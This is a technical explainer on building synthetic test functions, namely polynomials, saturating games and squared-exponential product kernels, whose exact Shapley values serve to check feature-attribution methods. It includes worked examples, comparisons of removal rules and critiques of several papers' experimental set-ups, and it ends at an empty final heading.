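# Synthetic test functions with exact Shapley values for checking feature-attribution methods

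## Shapley values and the need for known answers

A feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's output in a particular case among the model's inputs, giving each input a number. For example, if a credit model puts an applicant's risk of default at 31 per cent, the attribution might add 12 percentage points for the size of the loan and subtract 4 for a long record of employment. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

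When feature-attribution methods disagree about a trained model, either some of them are wrong or they measure different things, and there is no easy way to tell which from the model. One remedy is to test the methods on synthetic functions. A researcher writes down a function simple enough that the correct attributions can be worked out by algebra or brute force, runs an attribution method on it as if it were a trained model, and compares the results with the correct values. "Correct" here usually means the Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit among the members of a team that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

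### Why a trained model has no answer key

Even for a linear model, a feature's attribution depends on the value the feature is compared with. If f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, then feature i adds βᵢxᵢ to the output, but using βᵢxᵢ as the attribution implicitly compares xᵢ with 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model of height, weight and gender. If male is coded as 0, the gender feature of a male subject gets an attribution of 0. If male is coded as 1 and the coefficients are changed so that the model's predictions stay the same, the attribution for the same subject becomes −10.

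Tree ensembles and neural networks perform too many operations for anyone to read a feature's role from the parameters. Human judgement is a poor substitute. A mask around the bird in a photograph marks what a person would look at, but a classifier may have used the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) treats ground truth on real datasets as ill-defined for this reason.

It also matters whether a test's known answers describe the data or the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data-generating process from those that move the model's prediction. If a model is badly trained, an attribution method that explains it faithfully would fail a test based on the first set of features, even though it would pass one based on the second. Synthetic data alone do not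 solve this problem because training can produce an imperfect model that departs from the process behind the data, as *XAI-Units* (2025) points out. Applying the attribution method directly to the test function avoids the problem because no model has to be trained.

One could still try to measure a trained model directly by removing a feature and observing how the output changes. Most models cannot accept a missing value, so the tester has to substitute another, which may create an input unlike anything in the data. The tester therefore has to decide what "absent" means, then evaluate the model on very many combinations of absent features. Researchers do manage both for small models.

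### The Shapley formula

Number the features 1 to n and call the full set N. A coalition S is a subset of N whose features count as present while the rest count as absent. A value function v gives each coalition a number v(S), which stands for the model's output when only the features in S are present. The marginal contribution of feature i to S is the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Writing s for the number of features in S, the Shapley value of feature i is

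φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i.

The weights come from counting the orders in which the features can be added one at a time. In s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! orders, the members of S come before feature i and all the others come after it. If all orders are equally likely, the weight is therefore the probability that S is exactly the set of features added before i, and φᵢ is the average change in value when i is added.

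Four axioms characterise the rule:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between everything present and nothing present.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

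Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey set out the argument, which starts with a game whose value is 1 when every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T get nothing by the null-player axiom, and each member of T gets 1/|T| by symmetry and efficiency. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its attributions too.

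### A game with three features

Let f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₃ + 3x₁x₂x₃. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), and an absent feature takes the value 0. The eight coalition values are:

| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 |
| {1} | 4 |
| {2} | 2 |
| {3} | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 6 |
| {1, 3} | 10 |
| {2, 3} | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 15 |

With n = 3 the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining a single feature and 1/3 for joining a pair. Feature 1 adds 4 to the empty coalition, 4 to {2}, 10 to {3} and 13 to {2, 3}. The same subtraction for the other two features gives:

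φ₁ = 4/3 + 4/6 + 10/6 + 13/3 = 8

φ₂ = 2/3 + 2/6 + 2/6 + 5/3 = 3

φ₃ = 0/3 + 6/6 + 0/6 + 9/3 = 4

The three values add up to 15, the full output, as efficiency requires. Feature 3 contributes nothing alone but has a value of 4 because it raises the output whenever feature 1 is present. Simpler methods do not give the correct total. Removing each feature in turn from the full set lowers the output by 13, 5 and 9, which total 27. Adding each feature to the empty set raises the output by 4, 2 and 0, which total 6.

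### The cost of enumeration

That calculation used all eight coalition values, and for n features there are 2ⁿ. At a thousand evaluations a second, ten features (1,024 coalitions) take roughly one second, twenty (about a million) take 17 minutes, and fifty (about 10¹⁵) take 36,000 years. Faster hardware helps little, since each extra feature doubles the work. In a timing experiment in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025), brute force handled at most 20 features in 20 seconds. Sarpong and Commey also call exact evaluation generally infeasible above 20 features.

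Researchers are unlikely to find a fast algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for every value function. The problem is NP-hard (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026), so such an algorithm would also quickly solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

A single coalition value can also take a lot of computation if it is an average over many substitute values for the absent features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 test cases from a credit dataset with ten features, using a budget of 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows to supply the substitute values. One such run took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

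A model's special structure can make its exact Shapley values feasible to compute. TreeSHAP, an algorithm for ensembles of decision trees, computes them in time proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Test functions with many features are likewise designed so that the sum over coalitions simplifies enough to compute.

### Four ways of making a feature absent

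The formula leaves open where v comes from, and the test functions in this literature use four rules.

The zero baseline sets every absent feature to 0, so v(S) = f(x_S, 0), where x_S stands for the actual values of the present features. It requires one model call per coalition and no data.

The interventional value function instead averages over the absent features: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where X_rest follows the absent features' own distribution, regardless of the present features' values. Chen and colleagues call this "marginal". In practice, people estimate the average from rows of the training data.

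The observational value function is v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S], so the absent features follow their distribution given the present ones. It is harder to estimate than the interventional value function because few rows in a dataset match a given set of values exactly. The two give the same Shapley values when the features are independent, but when features are correlated, the observational version can give a nonzero value to a feature that the model doesn't use.

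Neutral-factor removal applies only to functions that are weighted sums of products, where each product has one factor per feature. It removes a feature by setting that feature's factor to 1 in every product. Mohammadi and colleagues use this rule for kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with stored training examples, with one factor per feature in each comparison. This rule, too, needs no background data.

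A product of two features shows how much the rules' results can differ. Let f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 1), where the features are independent and each has mean 2.

| Rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Observational | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Neutral-factor removal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

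With a baseline of zero, the product is zero unless both features are present, so each gets half the credit for the output. With the average input as the baseline, x₁ equals its mean and gets no credit, while x₂ is below its mean and lowers the product from 4 to 2. Neutral-factor removal compares each factor with 1, so x₁ = 2 gets credit and x₂ = 1 gets none. All three are reasonable ways to explain the same multiplication.

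### "Exact" means exact for one value function

Exact Shapley values are calculated without sampling error for a chosen value function, so two value functions can give different exact answers for the same input. Suppose f = x₁², where x₁ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the input to explain is x₁ = 1. With one feature, the Shapley formula reduces to v({1}) − v(∅), and v({1}) = 1. The zero baseline gives v(∅) = 0, so the attribution is 1. The interventional rule sets v(∅) to the average of x₁², which equals the variance, 1, so the attribution is 0. If the standard deviation of x₁ were 2, the interventional attribution would be −3, while the zero-baseline attribution would still be 1.

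For any fixed value function, exactly one attribution satisfies all four axioms, but the axioms don't specify which value function to use. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the background data are part of the quantity's definition, so two analysts with different background samples are, strictly speaking, estimating different quantities.

The exact Shapley values in a test must therefore use the same value function as the method being tested. If they used a zero baseline for f = x₁², a correct interventional implementation would appear to have an error of 1.

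### Teachers and surrogates

A teacher is the function a method has to explain, with true attributions that are known or can be computed. It can be a formula or a trained network with few enough features to enumerate. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) computed exact values by exhaustive summation for a language model reading 14 tokens and an image model with its input divided into 16 patches. They used TreeSHAP for their models of tabular data, which had up to 101 features.

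Many methods query the teacher a limited number of times, fit a second function, called the surrogate or student, to the outputs, and compute the surrogate's Shapley values instead of applying the Shapley formula to the teacher. The surrogate has a form that makes its Shapley values easy to compute. KernelSHAP, one of the most widely used estimators, works this way. Its surrogate is a weighted linear regression on which features are present, and if the regression used all 2ⁿ coalitions, its coefficients would equal the teacher's Shapley values exactly.

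Other surrogates have no such guarantee. If a surrogate cannot represent the teacher exactly, its attributions may converge to the wrong values no matter how many queries the user makes. Fumagalli and colleagues tested an uncorrected tree surrogate on the 14-token game. With 1,440 of the 16,384 possible calls, its Shapley values had a mean squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. A method that corrects for what the trees missed reduced the error to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵.

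Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) show in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* that if a surrogate differs from its teacher by at most ε on every coalition, each Shapley value is off by at most 2ε. Each marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so its error is at most 2ε, and the Shapley weights sum to one, so the weighted average of these contributions has the same bound. The bound requires closeness on every coalition, including unusual ones with about half the features missing. Researchers usually report surrogate fidelity as R squared over a sample of inputs, which is an average and doesn't guarantee closeness on every coalition.

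### Three questions a tester can put

People run these tests for different purposes, and it helps to say which one is in hand.

Small test functions whose Shapley values can be checked by hand are ideal for testing whether code computes the quantity it is supposed to compute. An algorithm described as exact should match the known values to within rounding error. Any larger gap means that the code has a bug or that it uses a different value function from the one behind the known values.

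Users of an estimator want to know how accurate it is with a limited number of model calls. Some error is expected, and the useful results are curves of error against the number of calls. This error can change which features appear most important. When Hwang and colleagues ran the same estimator twice on one loan refusal, with the same trained model and applicant, the two runs had no features in common among their top three.

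These two purposes can be hard to separate in practice. Heidari and colleagues compared their surrogate with a sampling method, KernelSHAP-IQ, on neural networks trained on a diabetes dataset, using exhaustive enumeration as the reference. The sampling method's mean squared error for single features rose from 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ at 100 calls to 15.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 1,000 calls. There were at most about 1,024 coalitions, so a sound estimator should have been nearly exact at 1,000 calls. The rise suggests a fault in the set-up more than a shortage of calls (perhaps the estimator and the reference filled in absent features differently), and it makes the comparison with the surrogate hard to interpret.

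Comparing attributions with exact Shapley values can't show whether the Shapley value is a good explanation, because the comparison takes it as the standard. Some researchers dispute that standard, and testing it requires other evidence. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed attributions from eight versions of the Shapley value to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight improved the reviewers' measured performance over seeing no explanation, though the explanations made them more confident in their decisions.

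## Polynomial teachers

Polynomials are the easiest teachers to write down, and under the zero baseline their Shapley values can be computed without enumerating feature subsets. Each term of a polynomial is a coefficient times a product of features. The features in a term share its value equally, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares across all terms.

### Equal shares

Start with a multilinear function, in which every term is a product of distinct features and nothing is squared or cubed. Write T for the set of features in a term and w(T) for the term's value at the input to explain, coefficient included. Setting an absent feature to 0 wipes out every term that contains it, so a coalition S keeps exactly the terms whose features all belong to S:

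v(S) = Σ w(T), summed over every T inside S.

The Möbius coefficients μ(T) of a value function v are the numbers whose sum over all subsets T of S is v(S), for every coalition S. Each coefficient μ(S) is the sum of (−1)^(s−t) × v(T) over all subsets T of S, where s and t are the sizes of S and T. For a pair, with v(∅) = 0, this gives μ({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}), which is what the two features add together beyond what each adds alone. A value function has only one set of Möbius coefficients, and the term values w(T) of a multilinear function satisfy the same equation, so they must be its Möbius coefficients.

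Now add the features one at a time in a random order. The amount μ(T) joins the total when the last member of T arrives, and it counts towards that feature's marginal contribution and no other's. Each member of T is equally likely to come last, so on average each receives μ(T)/|T|. Therefore

φᵢ = Σ μ(T)/|T|, summed over every T that contains i.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, prove the same rule algebraically and credit it to the economist John Harsanyi. The rule holds for any value function. Polynomials are special because few of their 2ⁿ Möbius coefficients are nonzero and the formula shows which ones.

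One example is the polynomial f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ − x₂x₃x₄, which has five input features but ignores the fifth. The input to be explained has every feature equal to 1.

| Term | Value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3x₁x₂ | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −x₂x₃x₄ | −1 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 3.5 | 7/6 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

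The attributions add up to 4, the function's output, and the calculation gives them without computing 32 coalition values. The rule also gives 8, 3 and 4 for the three-feature game in the previous section, matching the long calculation there.

Equal sharing does not depend on which factor made a product large. At the input (2, 1, 3, 1, 7), the last term is −3, and features 3 and 4 get −1 each, although feature 3 equals 3 and feature 4 equals 1. This equal split follows from the zero baseline.

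### Powers and averages

Raising features to powers barely changes the Shapley calculation under the zero baseline. The term 5x₁³x₂ is still zero if either feature is absent, so each feature gets half of the term's value. The divisor is the number of distinct features in the term (2), not its degree (4).

The interventional value function takes a little more algebra. Suppose the inputs are independent, and consider the term c·x₁ᵃ·x₂ᵇ. Averaging over an absent feature replaces its factor with a moment, such as m₁ = E[X₁ᵃ], the average of that power of the feature. (Without independence, the average of a product of absent factors would not split into separate moments.) Write each factor as its moment plus a deviation, so that x₁ᵃ = m₁ + d₁ and x₂ᵇ = m₂ + d₂, and multiply out:

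c(m₁ + d₁)(m₂ + d₂) = c·m₁m₂ + c·d₁m₂ + c·m₁d₂ + c·d₁d₂.

Making feature 1 absent sets d₁ to 0, just as the zero baseline sets x₁ to 0. The four pieces are therefore the Möbius coefficients of ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, and equal sharing applies as before. Feature 1 gets c·d₁m₂ plus half of c·d₁d₂.

For example, let f = x₁²x₂ at the input (2, 3), where both features follow a standard normal distribution. x₁² has mean 1 and x₂ has mean 0, so d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 3. The piece for {1} is 0, the piece for {2} is 3 and the piece for the pair is 9. The attributions are 4.5 for x₁ and 7.5 for x₂, whereas the zero baseline gives 6 for each.

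In the five-feature polynomial above, if each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the interventional values at the all-ones input are 17/8, 5/6, −7/24, −7/24 and 0. They sum to 2.375, the difference between the output of 4 and the average output of 1.625. The ranking stays the same here, although feature 1's value falls by 1.375.

A term with m distinct features breaks into 2ᵐ pieces under the interventional rule. The amount of computation therefore depends on the size of the largest term and the number of terms, and computing exact Shapley values for a hundred features is practical if no term contains more than five of them.

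### An integral along the diagonal

Some polynomials have too many terms to list. The product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₅₀) has about 10¹⁵ terms when multiplied out, but an integral gives its Shapley values without the expansion.

The trick is that 1/m equals the integral of t^(m−1) from t = 0 to t = 1. Putting this in place of 1/|T| in the equal-sharing formula gives

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ Dᵢ(t) dt, where Dᵢ(t) = Σ μ(T) t^(|T|−1), summed over every T that contains i.

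To evaluate Dᵢ(t), we multiply every feature except i by t, compute f once with feature i at its actual value and once with it at 0, and subtract the second result from the first. Terms without feature i cancel, and a term with m features, including i, is multiplied by tᵐ⁻¹. For feature 2 of the worked example, D₂(t) = 3t − t², and the integral is 3/2 − 1/3 = 7/6, as in the table.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen published this form in 1972. It corresponds to adding features in a random order, with each feature's arrival time drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t. For a multilinear function, scaling the other features by t gives exactly the average over these random coalitions of earlier arrivals, so the integral averages feature i's marginal contribution over all arrival times.

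For the fifty-factor product at all ones, Dᵢ(t) = (1 + t)⁴⁹, and its integral is (2⁵⁰ − 1)/50. The fifty shares sum to 2⁵⁰ − 1, which is the output at all ones minus the output with every feature at zero.

The integral can usually be computed numerically instead of by hand. If no term has more than ten features, Dᵢ(t) is a polynomial in t of degree at most nine, and a standard numerical rule (Gauss–Legendre quadrature) integrates it exactly from five values of t. This takes ten evaluations of the teacher per feature, or 1,000 for a hundred features, compared with about 10³⁰ coalitions. That makes high-dimensional teachers practical, including the degree-5 and degree-10 polynomials that Heidari and colleagues used in 50 and 100 dimensions. The interventional rule works the same way, with the other factors moving from their moments at t = 0 to their actual values at t = 1.

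An easy mistake is to scale a feature that appears with a power. For x₁³x₂ at (1, 1), scaling x₁ by t gives D₂(t) = t³ and an attribution of 1/4 instead of 1/2. Scaling x₁³ as a single factor gives the correct value.

The other concerns the weights. Heidari and colleagues recover the coefficients of a polynomial in t from its values at n points. On the plain diagonal, the coefficient of tˢ collects the terms with s + 1 features, so it should be divided by s + 1. Their derivation includes an extra factor that turns each coefficient into a sum of marginal contributions over coalitions of size s, which is then multiplied by the usual Shapley weight. The printed pseudocode keeps the Shapley weights but omits the factor. Followed literally, it gives feature 1 half its correct Shapley value when f = x₁ and a second feature is unused. Their code may well be right, but a polynomial with two features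 is enough to check.

### What each design choice stresses

For most estimators, a term's interaction order (the number of features in it) matters more than its degree. Raising a single feature to a high power makes the teacher harder for a surrogate to fit but adds no interaction. If the inputs are only 0 or 1, powers have no effect, since 0³ = 0 and 1³ = 1.

Interaction order matters because estimators make assumptions about it. KernelSHAP, for example, fits a linear surrogate. Many implementations add paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement (all the features left out). Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, in *PolySHAP*, prove that paired sampling produces exactly the same Shapley estimates as fitting a polynomial with pairwise terms. A teacher made only of single features and pairs is therefore an easy test for paired KernelSHAP, because the pairwise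 polynomial can match the teacher perfectly given enough coalitions. Exposing an error then requires terms with at least three features.

A sparse teacher can have few active features or few terms. A teacher with many inactive features tests whether a method gives them zero attribution. A teacher with few terms suits methods that look for a short list of interactions, so it may overstate how well they work. Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that trained networks also have few terms, at least locally. They report that, for a given input, usually fewer than 100 Möbius coefficients are large enough to matter, and that these approximate the network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of that input. But these coefficients change from input to input, whereas a polynomial teacher has the same terms everywhere.

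The signs of the coefficients determine how much the terms' contributions cancel. If all coefficients and inputs are positive, every active feature has a positive zero-baseline value, and even a crude measure of influence may rank the features correctly. With mixed signs, a feature can strongly affect the output and still have a Shapley value of zero. In f = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ at all ones, feature 1 gets 1/2 from the first term and −1/2 from the second, for a total of zero. A tester who labels feature 1 important because it appears in the formula will penalise a method that correctly gives it zero.

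### Functions with known baselines

So far the baseline has been assumed, but Ren and colleagues try to find the right one. For the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), they take it to be (2, 3), because setting either feature to that value makes the product zero. At the input (3, 4), the function then has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, w, and each feature gets w/2. With a baseline of (1, 1), there are four nonzero coefficients (2w, −4w, −3w and 6w), and the attributions become −w and 0. More generally, they prove that using m wrong baseline values can split one product into as many as 2ᵐ effects. Their method therefore searches for a baseline that keeps the number of effects small, by penalising effects that involve few features.

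The test of the search used 100 randomly generated functions of inputs that are 0 or 1, built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, powers and the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1). The correct baselines were derived from the formulas. In sigmoid(3x₁x₂ − 3x₃ − 1.5), for example, the output exceeds one half only when x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so the correct baseline is 0 for the first two features and 1 for the third.

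The learned baselines were correct for 98.1 to 98.7 per cent of features, depending on the starting point and which of two training objectives was used. On an older set of functions, where the correct baseline could be determined for 61 of 92 features, the figure was 87 to 92 per cent. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because a learned value counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Always answering 0 would score about 86 per cent on the twenty examples in the paper's appendix, where 187 of the 217 correct baselines are 0. The search beats that score by about 12 points, compared with about 48 points over random guessing.

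A separate experiment tested the Shapley values themselves, on functions built from addition, subtraction and multiplication. Ren and colleagues counted an attribution as correct if it was within 0.01 of the correct value. The share of correct attributions was 100 per cent with their learned baselines, 82.9 per cent with the zero baseline, 81.3 per cent with the baseline values used in SHAP (a popular attribution package), 72.6 per cent with the mean baseline and 33.9 per cent with KernelSHAP.

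The answer key depends on the paper's own definition of absence, though. One example is f = 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1) at the input (1, 1, 1, 0). The paper treats 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1) as one product, worth −1.5, and gives features 3 and 4 a share of −0.75 each. The zero baseline is equivalent to multiplying out the bracket to get 1.5x₃x₄ − 1.5x₃, which gives feature 3 all of the −1.5 and feature 4 nothing. Both calculations are exact. The paper's reason for using the first is that it has fewer pieces, which is reasonable, but the zero baseline's 17 per cent of "errors" then result from a different definition of absence.

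Some of the other errors may come from a fault in the set-up. In one printed example, feature 7 appears only in the term −4.23x₇ and equals 1. The paper lists its SHAP value as −0.010 and cites this as evidence that SHAP is unreliable. For a linear term, the interventional SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. According to the paper, each input is 1 with probability 0.7, so the value should be −4.23 × 0.3, or about −1.27. The listed value is more than a hundred times too small, which points to a set-up fault, and I would put little weight on the SHAP comparison until someone has found it.

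### Linear, saturating and interacting games

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) uses small artificial games to test a method for dividing credit among the people and companies whose images trained an image generator. The players are data contributors instead of input features, but the arithmetic is the same. The method samples coalitions, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the results as a surrogate, and runs TreeSHAP on it.

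They tested it on three games with 10 or 11 players. Let zᵢ be 1 if player i is present and 0 otherwise. The score is 0.25 plus the sum of the present players' weights, with the weights drawn from a standard normal distribution.

- In the linear game, the value is the score itself.
- In the saturating game, the value is 3 tanh(score/3), which flattens out near 3 and −3.
- In the interacting game, they first add 1.5z₀z₁ − z₂z₃ + 0.8z₄z₅ + 2z₀z₂z₄ to the score and then apply the same curve.

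Without the tanh curve, the interacting game would be an ordinary polynomial, and player 0's Shapley value, for example, would be its own weight plus 0.75 plus 2/3. With the tanh, the values can't be read from the coefficients this way, because every player's effect depends on all the others. In a game with two players, weights of 1 and no constant, each player is worth 0.96 alone, but the two are worth 1.75 together. The pair therefore has a Möbius coefficient of −0.18, even though the formula inside the tanh has no interaction term. Lu and colleagues got the true values by enumerating every coalition, which is easy with 1,024 or 2,048 of them.

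In the linear game, KernelSHAP's relative error was about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, and the tree surrogate did far worse. In the saturating game, the tree surrogate was more accurate once the budget was large enough, with an error of about 0.01 after 512 samples. In the interacting game at the same budget, KernelSHAP's error was 0.085 and the surrogate's was 0.010. These errors are averages over 60 trials. When a player with no effect was added, its attribution shrank towards zero as the budget grew. The attributions summed to within 0.006 of the correct total throughout.

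A single polynomial is a poor basis for ranking methods, since KernelSHAP did best on the linear game but the trees did best on the interacting one.

Lu and colleagues blame KernelSHAP's linear assumption for its error in the interacting game. That can't be the whole explanation, since the regression is exact when it uses every coalition. When it uses only a sample of coalitions, the interactions act as noise. Paired sampling would remove the noise from pairwise interactions, so KernelSHAP with paired sampling would probably have been a stronger baseline.

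The sampling budget also limits how far the test's results apply to the real task. With ten players, 512 samples equal half the number of possible coalitions. One of the paper's applications has 258 artists and samples only 700 of the 2²⁵⁸ possible coalitions. Dropping the tanh would have allowed a test at that size, with exact Shapley values computed from the coefficients, but the test would have lost the saturation it was meant to study.

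## Squared-exponential teachers and product kernels

Because they used a tanh curve, Lu and colleagues had to enumerate every coalition, which limited their games to 11 players. A squared-exponential function is also smooth, and each feature's effect again depends on all the others. But the function is a product with one factor per feature, so computing its exact Shapley values is practical for thousands of features.

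### From a distance to a product

The simplest teacher of this kind is a bump around a centre c:

f(x) = exp(−½[(x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)²]).

The squared-exponential teacher f(x) equals 1 at its centre c and falls towards 0 as x moves away in any direction. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so f(x) = u₁u₂…uₙ, where uⱼ = exp(−½(xⱼ − cⱼ)²). Each factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a single feature.

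For a more complicated shape, a tester can add up p bumps with different centres and positive or negative weights. The result is a kernel model, the same form that support vector machines, kernel ridge regression and the average prediction of a Gaussian process take when they use the squared-exponential kernel (also called the RBF kernel). In these models, the training examples are the centres, and training sets the weights. A sum of bumps is no longer one product, but by linearity its Shapley values are the weighted sum of the values for the separate bumps, so the rest of the algebra needs only one bump.

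Some other kernels also factorise, including one that uses absolute instead of squared differences. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a kernel whose distance includes a covariance matrix may not factorise, because the distance can contain cross terms such as (x₁ − c₁)(x₂ − c₂).

Listing the few nonzero Möbius coefficients, the shortcut for polynomials, doesn't work here. Under neutral-factor removal, writing each factor uⱼ as 1 + (uⱼ − 1) and multiplying out shows that the coefficient of a set T is the product of (uⱼ − 1) over its members, so all 2ⁿ coefficients are nonzero unless some factor equals exactly 1.

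### The PKeX-Shapley algorithm

PKeX-Shapley, Mohammadi and colleagues' algorithm for product kernels, uses neutral-factor removal, which replaces each absent feature's factor with 1. The value of a coalition is therefore the product of its members' factors, and the empty coalition has value 1.

For one bump and an input whose two factors are 0.5 and 0.8, the coalition values are 1 for the empty set, 0.5 for feature 1 alone, 0.8 for feature 2 alone and 0.4 for both. Feature 1 lowers the value by 0.5 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, −0.45. Feature 2 lowers the value by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.1 if it comes second, so its attribution is −0.15. The two attributions sum to −0.6, which is the change from 1 to 0.4.

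The algorithm reaches the same numbers without listing coalitions. Adding feature i to a coalition S multiplies the value by uᵢ, so the marginal contribution is (uᵢ − 1) times the product of the factors in S. The part (uᵢ − 1) is the same for every S and comes outside the Shapley sum. The Shapley weights depend only on the size of S, so for each size s the algorithm needs one number: the total of the products over all coalitions of s other features. Mathematicians call this total an elementary symmetric polynomial, eₛ. For three factors a, b and c, e₀ = 1, e₁ = a + b + c, e₂ = ab + ac + bc and e₃ = abc. The Shapley value is

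φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) × Σ W(s) eₛ, where W(s) is the usual Shapley weight for a coalition of size s, and s runs from 0 to n − 1.

In the two-factor example both weights are ½. For feature 1, e₀ = 1 and e₁ = 0.8, which gives (0.5 − 1)(0.5 + 0.4) = −0.45 as before.

These totals are quick to compute because they are the coefficients of the polynomial (1 + u₁z)(1 + u₂z)…, where eₛ is the coefficient of zˢ. Including one more factor takes one multiplication and one addition per coefficient, so computing a full set of totals takes about n² operations. But each feature needs its own set, with that feature's factor left out, and computing every set from scratch would take about n³ operations.

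A prefix–suffix recursion avoids the repetition. One pass from the first feature to the last builds a table of coefficients for the factors before each feature. A second pass, from the last to the first, builds a table for the factors after each feature and includes the Shapley weights. To leave out feature i, the algorithm multiplies matching entries from the two tables and sums the products.

Suppose a third feature has the factor 0.9. The weights are now 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. For feature 2, the first pass stores the coefficients 1 and 0.5, and the second stores 1/3 + 0.9/6 = 0.483 and 1/6 + 0.9/3 = 0.467. The products of matching coefficients add up to 1 × 0.483 + 0.5 × 0.467 = 0.717, so φ₂ = (0.8 − 1) × 0.717 = −0.143. The attributions for features 1 and 3 are −0.428 and −0.068. All three add up to −0.64, which matches the correct total of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 − 1.

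For a model with p centres, the time and memory needed for all n features grow as n²p, so doubling n quadruples both. In the authors' timings with 450 training examples, one explanation took 0.7 seconds for 500 features and 2.65 seconds for 1,000.

Because they had exact Shapley values, Mohammadi and colleagues could check a sampling estimator on models with too many features to enumerate every coalition. They trained support vector models on noisy linear data and ran a regression estimator similar to KernelSHAP, with paired sampling and the same value function. With 10 features, the error fell to about 0.005 using 200 coalitions. With 50 features, it was still above 1 using 10,000 coalitions and fell to about 0.05 using 100,000. The error measure, as printed, adds up the relative errors of all the features, so a total of 1 over 50 features is an average of 2 per cent each. A single feature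 with a true value near zero can dominate that total.

### A different removal rule can reverse a sign

Neutral-factor removal compares the input with the top of the bump, so no feature can receive a positive attribution if the bump has a positive weight. The interventional rule compares the input with an average input, which can change the sign of an attribution.

If the centre is 0 and the features are independent and standard normal, the average of exp(−½x²) is 1/√2, or about 0.707. The factor for each absent feature then takes this value instead of 1.

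| Rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral-factor removal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.566 | 0.4 | −0.156 | 0.056 |

A factor of 0.8 puts feature 2 about 0.67 standard deviations from the centre. The factor is below its peak but above its average, so feature 2 lowers the output relative to the peak and raises it relative to the average. An exact interventional method would therefore fail a test against neutral-factor values, because it would give feature 2 the opposite sign.

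The removal rule can also change how features rank by absolute value. At the input (0, 1.01), the factors are 1 and 0.6. Feature 2 ranks first under neutral-factor removal, which gives attributions of 0 and −0.4, but second under the interventional rule, which gives 0.191 and −0.091.

The zero baseline agrees with neutral-factor removal for a single bump centred at 0, because setting a feature to 0 makes its factor 1. With several centres the two usually differ, because no single input is at the centre of every bump.

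The interventional answer also depends on the width of the bump and on the data. Mohammadi and colleagues generate one of their test datasets with a narrower bump, exp(−Σx²), whose factors each average 0.577 for standard normal inputs. If the two features in the table were always equal, v(∅) would be 0.577 instead of 0.5. When Mohammadi and colleagues compared how well different methods recover active features, PKeX-Shapley used neutral factors for absent features, while the other methods filled them in from 100 background rows, so the methods were estimating different quantities.

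### Why interpolation breaks down

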